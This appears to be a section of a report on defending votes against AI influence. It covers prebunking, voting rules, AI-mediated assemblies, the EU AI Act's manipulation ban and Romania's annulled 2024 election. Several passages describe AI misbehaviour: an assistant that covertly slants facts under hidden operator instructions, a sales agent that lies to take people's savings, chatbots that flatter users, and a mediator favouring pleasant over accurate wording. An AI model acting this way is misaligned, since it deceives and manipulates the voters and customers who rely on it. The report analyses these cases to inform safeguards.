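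In *How Effective Are Gamified Inoculation Interventions?* (2023), Modirrousta-Galian and Higham found that Bad News and a similar game made people more likely to call any news false, without improving their ability to tell true news from false. Separate data in *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* suggested the same. The best recent evidence is more favourable. In *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation* (2026), Simchon, Zipori and colleagues reanalysed 33 experiments with about 37,000 people and found that both games and videos improved this ability. Sander van der Linden, a co-author, helped to develop Bad News.

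People who do well on a test may not use the lesson while scrolling through their phones. In *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025) showed people a 90-second video about emotional manipulation partway through a simulated feed. In four experiments with 3,832 people, the video clearly reduced sharing of manipulative posts only when every post came from a set written to test that one tactic. It had little or no effect when the feed contained real posts or other kinds of manipulation.

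The strongest evidence from an actual election concerns specific rumours. Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (*AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, 2026) studied 5,432 registered voters in the two weeks before the 2024 American presidential election. They gave some of the voters AI-written rebuttals, as an article or a chatbot conversation, and then had all of them read real articles that spread rumours about voter fraud or faulty voter rolls. The rebuttals lowered belief in the rumours by 0.32 points on a scale from 0 to 10, and by 0.20 when the researchers asked again after the election. They also lowered belief in rumours they hadn't mentioned, by almost half a point.

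The same voters became slightly more confident that officials would count the national vote accurately, so the rebuttals didn't simply make them suspicious of everything. But that gain was no longer detectable after the election. The main results don't show whether the voters would still have believed a true report of a mistake by election officials. An inexpensive article reduced belief in the rumours about as well as a chatbot. But few voters received the article, so the study could have missed a modest difference between the two.

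The effects of prebunking can last longer than that study measured. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* reports five experiments with 11,759 people, in which texts and videos could remain effective for a month. The effects of games faded faster, and reminders restored some of the lost effect. A council could therefore teach voters a month before the referendum and remind them in the last week. However, most of this research used posts and headlines, and *AI Watchdog* (2026) points out that nobody knows whether the lessons carry over to a chatbot conversation that mixes helpful and manipulative replies.

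### What voting rules can and can't protect

Rules for making a decision apply to everybody, including people who never read a warning. A secret ballot, for example, stops others from checking how someone voted, so they can't reliably buy or coerce votes. Postal voting weakens this protection because someone can watch the voter fill in the ballot. Ballot secrecy also doesn't prevent an AI assistant from changing a voter's mind before she votes. Her chat history with the assistant may also reveal what she decided.

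A waiting period gives people time to check late claims and lets the effect of persuasion fade. Hackenburg and colleagues found that about 60% of a chatbot's effect disappeared within a month. If the campaigns had to stop a month before the vote, most of the effect of their last conversations would be gone by then. But the effect of accurate arguments fades too, and Nora's assistant would keep answering questions during that month.

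Some countries require two votes for important changes. Sweden's parliament, for instance, must pass a constitutional amendment twice, with a general election in between. This rule protects existing law better than it protects the public's judgement, because it makes manipulation less likely to force a change through but more likely to block one. If a manipulative campaign has an independent one-in-ten chance of tipping each vote, its chance of forcing a change through falls to 1%, since it must tip both votes. Its chance of blocking a change rises to 19%, since it needs to tip only one.

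A citizens' assembly is a group of people chosen by lot who hear evidence and discuss a question over several days or weekends. Ireland's assembly of 2016–2018 had 99 members chosen this way and a judge as chair. It recommended lifting the constitutional restriction on abortion, and about two thirds of voters agreed in a 2018 referendum. Members of such assemblies have time to question witnesses, and nobody can target them before the draw because nobody knows who they will be.

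The draw doesn't remove influence that is already widespread. If half the voters use the same slanted assistant, about half the members probably do too. Once their names are public, the members are also an easier target than the electorate. An assembly that rejects the tax by 55 to 45 would approve it if six members switched, whereas reversing a referendum lost by 520,000 to 480,000 would take more than 20,000 switches. Organisers can keep the names private until the end and give all members the same published evidence, which outsiders can check.

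An assembly or council can also consult several advisers instead of one, since sharing one adviser can make a large group less reliable even when the adviser is more accurate than each member. Suppose three advisers are each wrong about the tax 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. If all three instead use the same AI model, which gives them all the wrong answer 5% of the time, and their remaining errors are independent, each is still wrong 10% of the time but the majority is wrong 5.8% of the time. Adding more advisers who use that model cannot bring the majority's error rate below 5%.

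The organiser should ask which models and documents the advisers used, and collect each adviser's report before the advisers see one another's. Members can write down a first opinion before they hear any advice. An auditor can then compare that opinion with the final vote, even though it won't be free of influence.

### AI as a mediator

AI may also help a group to discuss a question. In 2024, Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a study in *Science* of the Habermas Machine, a system named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who wrote about how fair discussion can lead to agreement. It works with small groups in these steps:

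1. Each member writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age.
2. A language model drafts several statements that might express the group's shared view.
3. Another model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings to select one.
4. The members criticise the statement, and the system uses their criticisms to write a revised version.

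The study had 5,734 participants in the UK. They preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points after the discussions. The results also held in an online citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the population. The human mediators were not trained professionals, so the study doesn't show that people would prefer the machine's statements to those of an experienced mediator. Greater agreement also doesn't mean that a group is more likely to be right.

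A larger public use followed in early 2025 in Bowling Green, Kentucky, where nearly 8,000 residents took part in an online consultation about the area's future. They proposed about 4,000 ideas and cast more than a million votes on them, and AI tools from Google's Jigsaw unit sorted and summarised the results. The AI had a smaller role than in the DeepMind study, because people wrote the ideas and voted on them directly. Anyone who doubted the summary could compare it with the votes. But the residents chose to take part, so they weren't a random sample.

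The main objection to AI mediation is that a mediator is itself a shared influence. Suppose 200 towns each hold an assembly of 100 people about the same tax, and every assembly uses a mediator that lowers support by two points. Nobody would notice this in one town, because random selection of the members alone typically changes the result by about five points. When the results from all 200 towns are averaged, the typical error from random selection falls to about a third of a point, but the two-point shift remains.

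The method of choosing statements adds to the concern, because selecting drafts for their predicted appeal to members may favour pleasant wording over accurate wording, much as training on users' ratings made ChatGPT flatter people. This is more serious when a statement is about what the tax will cost than when it describes what members value, since members are the best judges of whether it describes their values correctly.

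Organisers can reduce the danger by using different models in different assemblies, publishing the original opinions beside the final statement, and letting dissenters write their own statements. They could also measure the slant by choosing 100 of the 200 assemblies at random to have human mediators. A two-point difference would be almost three times the typical error due to chance, so they would probably detect it.

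### Comparing the measures

The experiments on warnings measured resistance to AI directly, but the evidence for most of the voting rules comes from calculation or from experience before chatbots.

| Measure | What it defends against | Tested effect | Cost or gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label saying that AI wrote a message | Confusion about the author | No detectable effect on persuasion by text or chatbot | Can lower belief in true headlines |
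| Warning that a chatbot may be trying to persuade | Open argument | Roughly halves persuasion straight afterwards | Almost free, but may wear off and may block accurate corrections |
| Warning about flattery or biased writing suggestions | Influence without open argument | No reliable reduction | May make users feel safer than they are |
| Prebunking | Known tactics and rumours | Better discrimination in tests; 0.32 points out of 10 less belief in election rumours; little effect in realistic feeds | Needs reminders; largely untested in AI conversations |
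| Secret ballot | Bribes and threats | Not tested against AI | Cheap, but does nothing about a trusted source |
| Waiting period | Late claims and short-lived persuasion | About 60% of a chatbot's effect fades in a month | Delay; accurate arguments fade too |
| Citizens' assembly | Targeting before the draw; lack of time to study the question | Not tested against AI | Expensive; a small group is easier to target once its members are known |
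| Several advisers | One adviser's mistakes | Three AI advisers helped people more than one, and five no more than three | Extra fees; little gain if the advisers share a model |
| AI mediator | Failure to find common ground | Preferred to untrained human mediators 56% of the time; agreement up by about eight points | Cheap to repeat, but any slant reaches every group that uses it |

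## Setting legal limits and judging whether a vote was free

Legislators have gone further than warnings and voting rules, which don't punish anyone, by banning some kinds of AI influence. In December 2024, a Romanian court cancelled a presidential election because it believed an online campaign had distorted the vote.

### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that manipulate people into harmful decisions. The ban took effect on 2 February 2025, according to the law blog Inside Privacy. Under the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), it applies only if four conditions all hold:

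1. Somebody puts the AI system on the market, supplies it or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. These techniques are meant to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to one they would not otherwise have made.
4. The decision causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

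Subliminal techniques work outside conscious awareness, such as flashing an image too briefly for people to notice. The Act doesn't define manipulative or deceptive techniques. The European Commission interprets manipulative techniques as those that are designed to, or objectively aim to, influence people in a way that undermines their autonomy, typically by exploiting biases or weaknesses. It interprets deceptive techniques as those that present false or misleading information.

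Philosophers disagree about whether a program can manipulate people if nobody intended it to. This question matters less under the Act because, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out, the ban applies even without an intention to manipulate. A program that learned to frighten parents because fear won votes could be using a banned technique. The Commission exempts incidental manipulation if the provider took suitable precautions. It is also lenient about a chatbot's accidental falsehoods if the provider warned users and built in safeguards, but it may not be when the chatbot is used in a sensitive area such as elections.

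A minor influence is not a material distortion. Authorities will usually ask how an average member of the targeted group would respond, a test the Commission borrows from consumer law. They can act before harm occurs if it is reasonably likely. The harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. Whether it is significant depends on how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are.

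### A dishonest sales agent and a slanted assistant

The ban almost certainly applies if a company's AI agent phones people, claims to work for their bank and talks them into moving €8,000 of savings into a worthless investment. The agent lies about who is calling and what it is selling, an average customer who knew the truth would keep the money, and losing €8,000 is a serious financial harm. If the company had chosen older people to exploit their reduced mental capacity, it would instead violate Article 5(1)(b), which protects people who are vulnerable because of age, disability or social and economic circumstances.

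If the agent used a false countdown to sell a €15 phone case, the harm would probably be too small for the ban to apply. Consumer law doesn't require significant harm, so it could still prohibit the trick.

If Nora's village is in the EU, her assistant's slanted choice of facts about the tax might count as a deceptive technique. She doesn't know about the operator's instructions, and EU judges have held in consumer cases that even accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts a decision.

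The other conditions are much harder to meet. In the eight-week experiment, the stealth assistant changed an estimated 2% or so of the votes of the people it reached, so an average user would vote the same way with or without the assistant's slant. The Commission's list of harms also does not include a lost referendum. The Commission accepts that harm to individuals can combine with wider harm to society, and it counts the number of people affected, but it wants the effects on individuals to be "always material and significant in each case".

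| Condition | Dishonest sales agent | Assistant with a slight political slant |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody supplies or uses it | Yes | Yes |
| Subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique | Yes, it lies about the caller and the investment | Perhaps, because it hides a deliberate selection |
| Material distortion of an average person's decision | Yes | Probably not, since most users would vote the same way |
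| Significant harm | Yes, people lose their savings | Probably not, unless it changed the result and this did serious damage |
| Does the ban apply? | Almost certainly | Probably not |

The ban therefore doesn't cover the influence that makes a shared source dangerous. A 2% chance of changing somebody's vote is a minor effect on that person, but it adds up to thousands of votes when an assistant has a large audience. An authority could try to stop this by arguing that the Act also protects "a group of persons" and aims to safeguard democracy. But the Commission wants authorities to interpret the ban narrowly because the ban carries the Act's highest fines. A lower threshold would also let officials punish a provider because they considered its assistant's answers about a tax unbalanced.

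Other EU laws cover part of this gap without requiring anyone to prove harm. Political advertisers must label their advertisements and get people's explicit consent before using their personal data to target them online. The largest platforms must assess and reduce the risks that their ranking systems create for society.

### Who enforces the ban

Each EU country appoints market surveillance authorities, the bodies that check whether products are safe. They can investigate on their own initiative, and anyone who suspects a violation can complain to them. A company that breaks the ban faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. If a case affects several countries, the European Commission can decide whether the system is illegal. This also gives some protection against a national authority that favours one side in a referendum.

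Countries had until 2 August 2025 to appoint these authorities, and the rules on fines began to apply the same day. By December 2026 the ban had been law for almost two years, but the power to fine companies had existed for little more than one. The Commission's guidelines don't bind judges, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle how much distortion is material and whether the loss of a fair referendum is a significant harm.

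### Other ways to draw the line

In *Why we need a right not to be manipulated* (The Guardian, 2025), Cass Sunstein observes that many countries already give people a right not to be defrauded or even deceived, and argues for a right not to be manipulated as well. In *Epilogue* (2025), he writes that the worst cases of manipulation include hidden influences that weaken people's ability to reflect on a choice. His examples are mostly commercial, such as companies that make it easy to sign up and exhausting to cancel. A customer who wins such a case can get the money back, but it is less clear what remedy a court could give Nora after the referendum.

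International human rights law comes closer to her situation. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects freedom of thought and the right to hold opinions without interference, and governments may not restrict either. In 1996 the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty, wrote that voters should be free from "manipulative interference of any kind". But because these rights are absolute, judges can't weigh them against a campaigner's freedom of speech, so they would have to define interference very narrowly to avoid condemning ordinary campaigns.

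China's internet regulator published draft rules in December 2025 for AI that imitates human personality. The rules would forbid providers from using emotional traps or misleading information to draw users into unreasonable decisions, and would require a reminder after two hours of continuous use. A ban on causing unreasonable decisions could cover the slight slant that the EU's ban misses. But Chinese law also requires generative AI to uphold "core socialist values", so the government would be policing manipulation while requiring a political slant.

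In the United States, the First Amendment would make a general ban on manipulative political speech very hard to defend. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals because it did not accept falsehood alone as a sufficient reason to punish speech. In October 2024 a federal judge blocked most of a California law against deceptive AI-made election content. Legislators have more freedom to ban fraud, misleading product advertising, and lies about how or when to vote. They could therefore ban AI sales agents that deceive customers, but probably not AI assistants that give politically slanted answers.

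### The Romanian election of 2024

European courts had annulled presidential votes before. Ukraine's did so in 2004 because of widespread fraud, and Austria's in 2016 because officials had mishandled postal votes and passed early results to the media. Romania's Constitutional Court annulled an election because of how a candidate had reached voters before polling day. European Court of Human Rights' *Călin Georgescu against Romania* (2025) and other accounts give the following sequence:

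- **24 November 2024.** Călin Georgescu, an independent candidate, wins the first round with 22.94% of the vote. His average in earlier polls was only about 5%, according to the Polish research institute OSW (2024).
- **27 November.** Two other candidates ask the Constitutional Court to annul the result.
- **28 November.** The court orders a recount. The Supreme Council of National Defence announces that it has seen signs of cyber-attacks, and that TikTok gave one candidate preferential treatment.
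- **2 December.** The court confirms the result.
- **4 December.** President Klaus Iohannis declassifies the intelligence notes that the council had discussed.
- **6 December.** The court unanimously annuls the whole election on its own initiative. Romanians abroad are already voting in the run-off, as International IDEA's *Constitutional Court annuls presidential election* (2024) notes.

The Romanian Intelligence Service's declassified note described about 25,000 TikTok accounts that had become very active in the two weeks before the vote. Almost 800 of them dated from 2016 but had done very little before those two weeks. The service also reported that one TikTok user had paid $381,000 in a month to people who promoted Georgescu. Georgescu had told the electoral authority that his campaign spent nothing. The intelligence services compared the operation with Russian campaigns elsewhere but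 didn't publish proof that Russia had run it.

AI seems to have played a small part. The Constitutional Court criticised the candidate's use of "digital technologies and artificial intelligence", but its specific findings concerned TikTok's ranking algorithm, unlabelled advertising and undeclared money. A ranking algorithm is a form of AI, and it can act as a shared source by deciding what millions of people see. But the judges did not identify any language model that had written posts or run accounts. The case therefore helps in deciding how to judge an election after an influence campaign, but it is little evidence of what a swarm of AI agents can do.

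### What the court decided

The judges held that voters have a right to accurate information about the candidates, and to protection from unlawful and disproportionate influence on their votes. They found that algorithms had promoted Georgescu aggressively while his material lacked the labels Romanian law requires, which misled voters and gave him an unfair advantage over his rivals. They also found that his declaration that he had spent nothing was inconsistent with the size of his campaign. They concluded that these violations had affected the whole election, but didn't estimate how many votes had changed.

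The court judged the conditions of the campaign and did not examine individual voters' minds. Someone who had watched a hundred unlabelled videos might still have chosen Georgescu for her own reasons. The judges avoided having to decide what makes a choice autonomous by looking at labels, money and exposure. As a result, their evidence that the campaign was unfair was much stronger than their evidence that voters had not chosen freely.

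Georgescu complained to the European Court of Human Rights, which unanimously rejected the case in February 2025 without assessing the evidence. The judges explained that the right to free elections in the European Convention covers the choice of a legislature, and that Romania's president isn't part of one.

### The Venice Commission's criteria

The Venice Commission is a group of constitutional law experts who advise the Council of Europe. Its members declined to judge the Romanian decision, but the Venice Commission's *Urgent Report on the Cancellation of Election Results by Constitutional Courts* (2025) sets out when a court may annul an election:

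- Annulment must be a last resort, in very exceptional circumstances.
- The court must rely on clearly established facts that prove serious violations.
- The violations must raise "genuine and objective doubts" about the result. The court doesn't have to prove that they changed it, which the Commission considers "too high a hurdle".
- The candidates affected must be able to present evidence and arguments.
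- The court must state precisely what the violations and the evidence were, and may not rely solely on classified intelligence.
- If a court can act on its own initiative at all, the law must regulate this clearly and limit it to exceptional cases.

The Commission also distinguishes what candidates say from how they pay for it. It finds it hard to see how the content of a candidate's messages could justify an annulment, since voters and rivals often disagree about what is true and candidates have freedom of expression. Secret funding and unlabelled advertising are different because a judge can check them against a written rule. Popularity on social media doesn't prove that a candidate broke such a rule, so the judge has to work out whether support from other people's accounts belonged to the campaign.

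This was a difficulty in Romania. In December 2024 the Romanian news site Snoop reported that the National Liberal Party, which had its own candidate, had paid for a TikTok influencer campaign that ended up helping Georgescu. If so, a rival party funded part of the suspicious activity.

*Venice Commission*, by the Romanian human rights group APADOR-CH, argues that the annulment violated several democratic standards. Later statements by the annulment's defenders lend this some support. *Presidential Administration responds to AUR report* (Rachieru, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the office of President Nicușor Dan acknowledged that the evidence had been "incomplete at the time of the ruling". The office added that later checks had confirmed the indications the court relied on. But if the judges had no time to verify the evidence, they could hardly have met the requirement of clearly established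 facts that the Venice Commission had set in 2020.

### Proving that influence changed a result

Someone asking a court to declare a vote unfree would ideally show that an influence occurred, that it was unlawful and that it changed the result. Platform records and bank transfers can reveal fake accounts and secret payments, which judges can check against election law. To decide whether the influence changed the result, judges would need to know how people would have voted without it.

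Judges can often work out whether counting mistakes could have changed a result. In Austria's 2016 run-off, irregularities affected about 78,000 votes, which could have changed the result because the winner led by only about 31,000. Nobody found evidence of deliberate fraud, and the same candidate won the repeat election.

Unlike ballot fraud, influence on opinions leaves no suspect ballots to count. Ballot secrecy hides who switched, and neither polls nor voters' own explanations can reliably reveal it. If a campaign goes viral, there may also be no unexposed group for comparison. Experiments can suggest a likely range for the number of votes changed, but the range will often be too wide to show whether the campaign changed the result.

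Suppose the tax loses by 520,000 votes to 480,000, and investigators prove that an illegal campaign reached 300,000 people who would otherwise have voted Yes. Experiments suggest that it switched 1% to 10% of them to No, or 3,000 to 30,000 people. The campaign changed the result only if it switched more than 20,000 people. If every figure in the range is equally likely, the chance that it did is about 37%. The Venice Commission's comparison of national standards shows that different countries could reach different verdicts on this evidence.

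| What a court must find | Example | Verdict on the tax referendum |
|---|---|---|
| A violation of a rule that exists to prevent manipulation | Austria | Annul, if the campaign broke such a rule |
| A concrete and not entirely remote possibility that the result changed | Germany | Annul |
| A changed result is more likely than not | Norway, Romania | Uphold |
| Proof that the result changed | Rejected by the Venice Commission | Uphold |

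The same reasoning applies to the Romanian figures. Georgescu received about 350,000 more votes than Marcel Ciolacu, who came third, a margin of about one in six of Georgescu's votes. He would have missed the run-off without illegal promotion if it had won him at least that many votes from people who would otherwise have stayed at home or chosen a minor candidate. A smaller effect could have changed who faced him, because Elena Lasconi beat Ciolacu to second place by fewer than 3,000 votes.

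President Dan's office argues that the court didn't need to measure the campaign's effect, and that the effect is obvious because Georgescu rose from 3% in a poll two weeks before the vote to 23% on the day. The rise needs explaining, but illegal promotion is only one possible explanation. The polls may have missed his supporters, or people may have liked his lawful messages. Even if TikTok produced most of the rise, some of his videos would have spread without fake accounts or secret payments. The Venice Commission lists Romania among the countries that appear to require a changed result to be more likely than not, so the court should at least have explained why one in six votes was a plausible figure.

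### The rerun and later findings

The December ruling didn't ban Georgescu from running again, as Pieńkowski (2024) notes in *Constitutional Court Nullifies Romania’s Presidential Election*. But the Central Electoral Bureau rejected his new candidacy in March 2025, and the Constitutional Court upheld this. The nationalist George Simion led the first round of the rerun on 4 May with about 41% of the vote. Nicușor Dan, then the mayor of Bucharest, beat him in the run-off on 18 May with 53.6%. Simion asked the court to annul that election too, alleging foreign interference, and the judges unanimously refused.

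Politicians have given different accounts of what was wrong with the first vote. In December 2024 Ciolacu, then prime minister, said that Russian interference had "blatantly distorted" the results, according to Romania Insider's *Romanian Constitutional Court annuls presidential election, orders complete restart*. By November 2026 President Dan was stressing that Russian influence was not the legal reason for the annulment, as Nitu (2026) reports in *Nicușor Dan, despre anularea alegerilor prezidențiale*. The two statements are compatible, since the court relied on campaign rules, but many voters had understood the ruling as a response to Russia.

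Georgescu is now on trial with the mercenary leader Horațiu Potra and 20 others. Dumitrescu (2026), in *Romania’s High Court clears trial of far-right ex-candidate Georgescu*, reports that judges allowed the case to begin in August 2026. Prosecutors accuse the defendants of actions against the constitutional order and allege that they planned violent unrest after the annulment. A verdict will therefore not show how many votes the TikTok campaign changed. On the second anniversary of the annulment, Digi24's *Doi ani de la anularea alegerilor prezidențiale din 2024 și niciun raport* (2026) noted that there was still no report on what had happened.

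### Protecting the vote or overriding it

The best argument for the power to annul an election is that campaign rules would otherwise be useless against a candidate who broke them and won. A fine means little to someone who has gained the presidency. The Venice Commission accepts that judges need an effective remedy for gross violations, and that in extreme cases this may mean a new election. An annulment also leaves the choice of winner to voters, who decide again, ideally after they have learned who paid for the first campaign.

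But the Romanian judges also set aside more than nine million votes, including those of people who had never opened TikTok. Lasconi, who had reached the run-off against Georgescu, called the decision "trampling on democracy". Verfassungsblog's *The Second Round that Wasn't* (2024), written the day after the ruling, calls it extreme and deeply concerning. The judges had confirmed the same result four days before they annulled it, and the annulment kept the incumbent president in office.

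A low standard of proof would also give attackers a new way to interfere. A foreign government that expects a candidate it dislikes to win narrowly could run clumsy fake accounts in that candidate's favour and make sure that investigators find them. If the mere possibility of a changed result were enough, the government might get the election annulled without persuading a single voter. It would at least damage confidence in the result, which Farrell and Schneier describe as an attack in its own right.

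An annulment is easiest to defend when the new vote comes quickly and the same candidates can stand, because voters can then overrule the judges. Romania held a new election within six months, but Georgescu's 2.1 million supporters could not vote for him. The Venice Commission compared national laws in 2009 and found that most countries did not exclude a candidate whose violations had led to an annulment. There can be good reasons for exclusion, for example a criminal conviction, but Georgescu had not been convicted of anything when the bureau rejected him.

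Authorities can avoid much of this dilemma by acting before polling day. The Venice Commission recommends resolving complaints about a campaign before voting begins. If a heavily promoted candidate declares no spending, an official can demand the accounts, order the platform to label the videos and tell the public what the investigation has found. These steps require evidence of a violation, but not proof that it changed anyone's vote.
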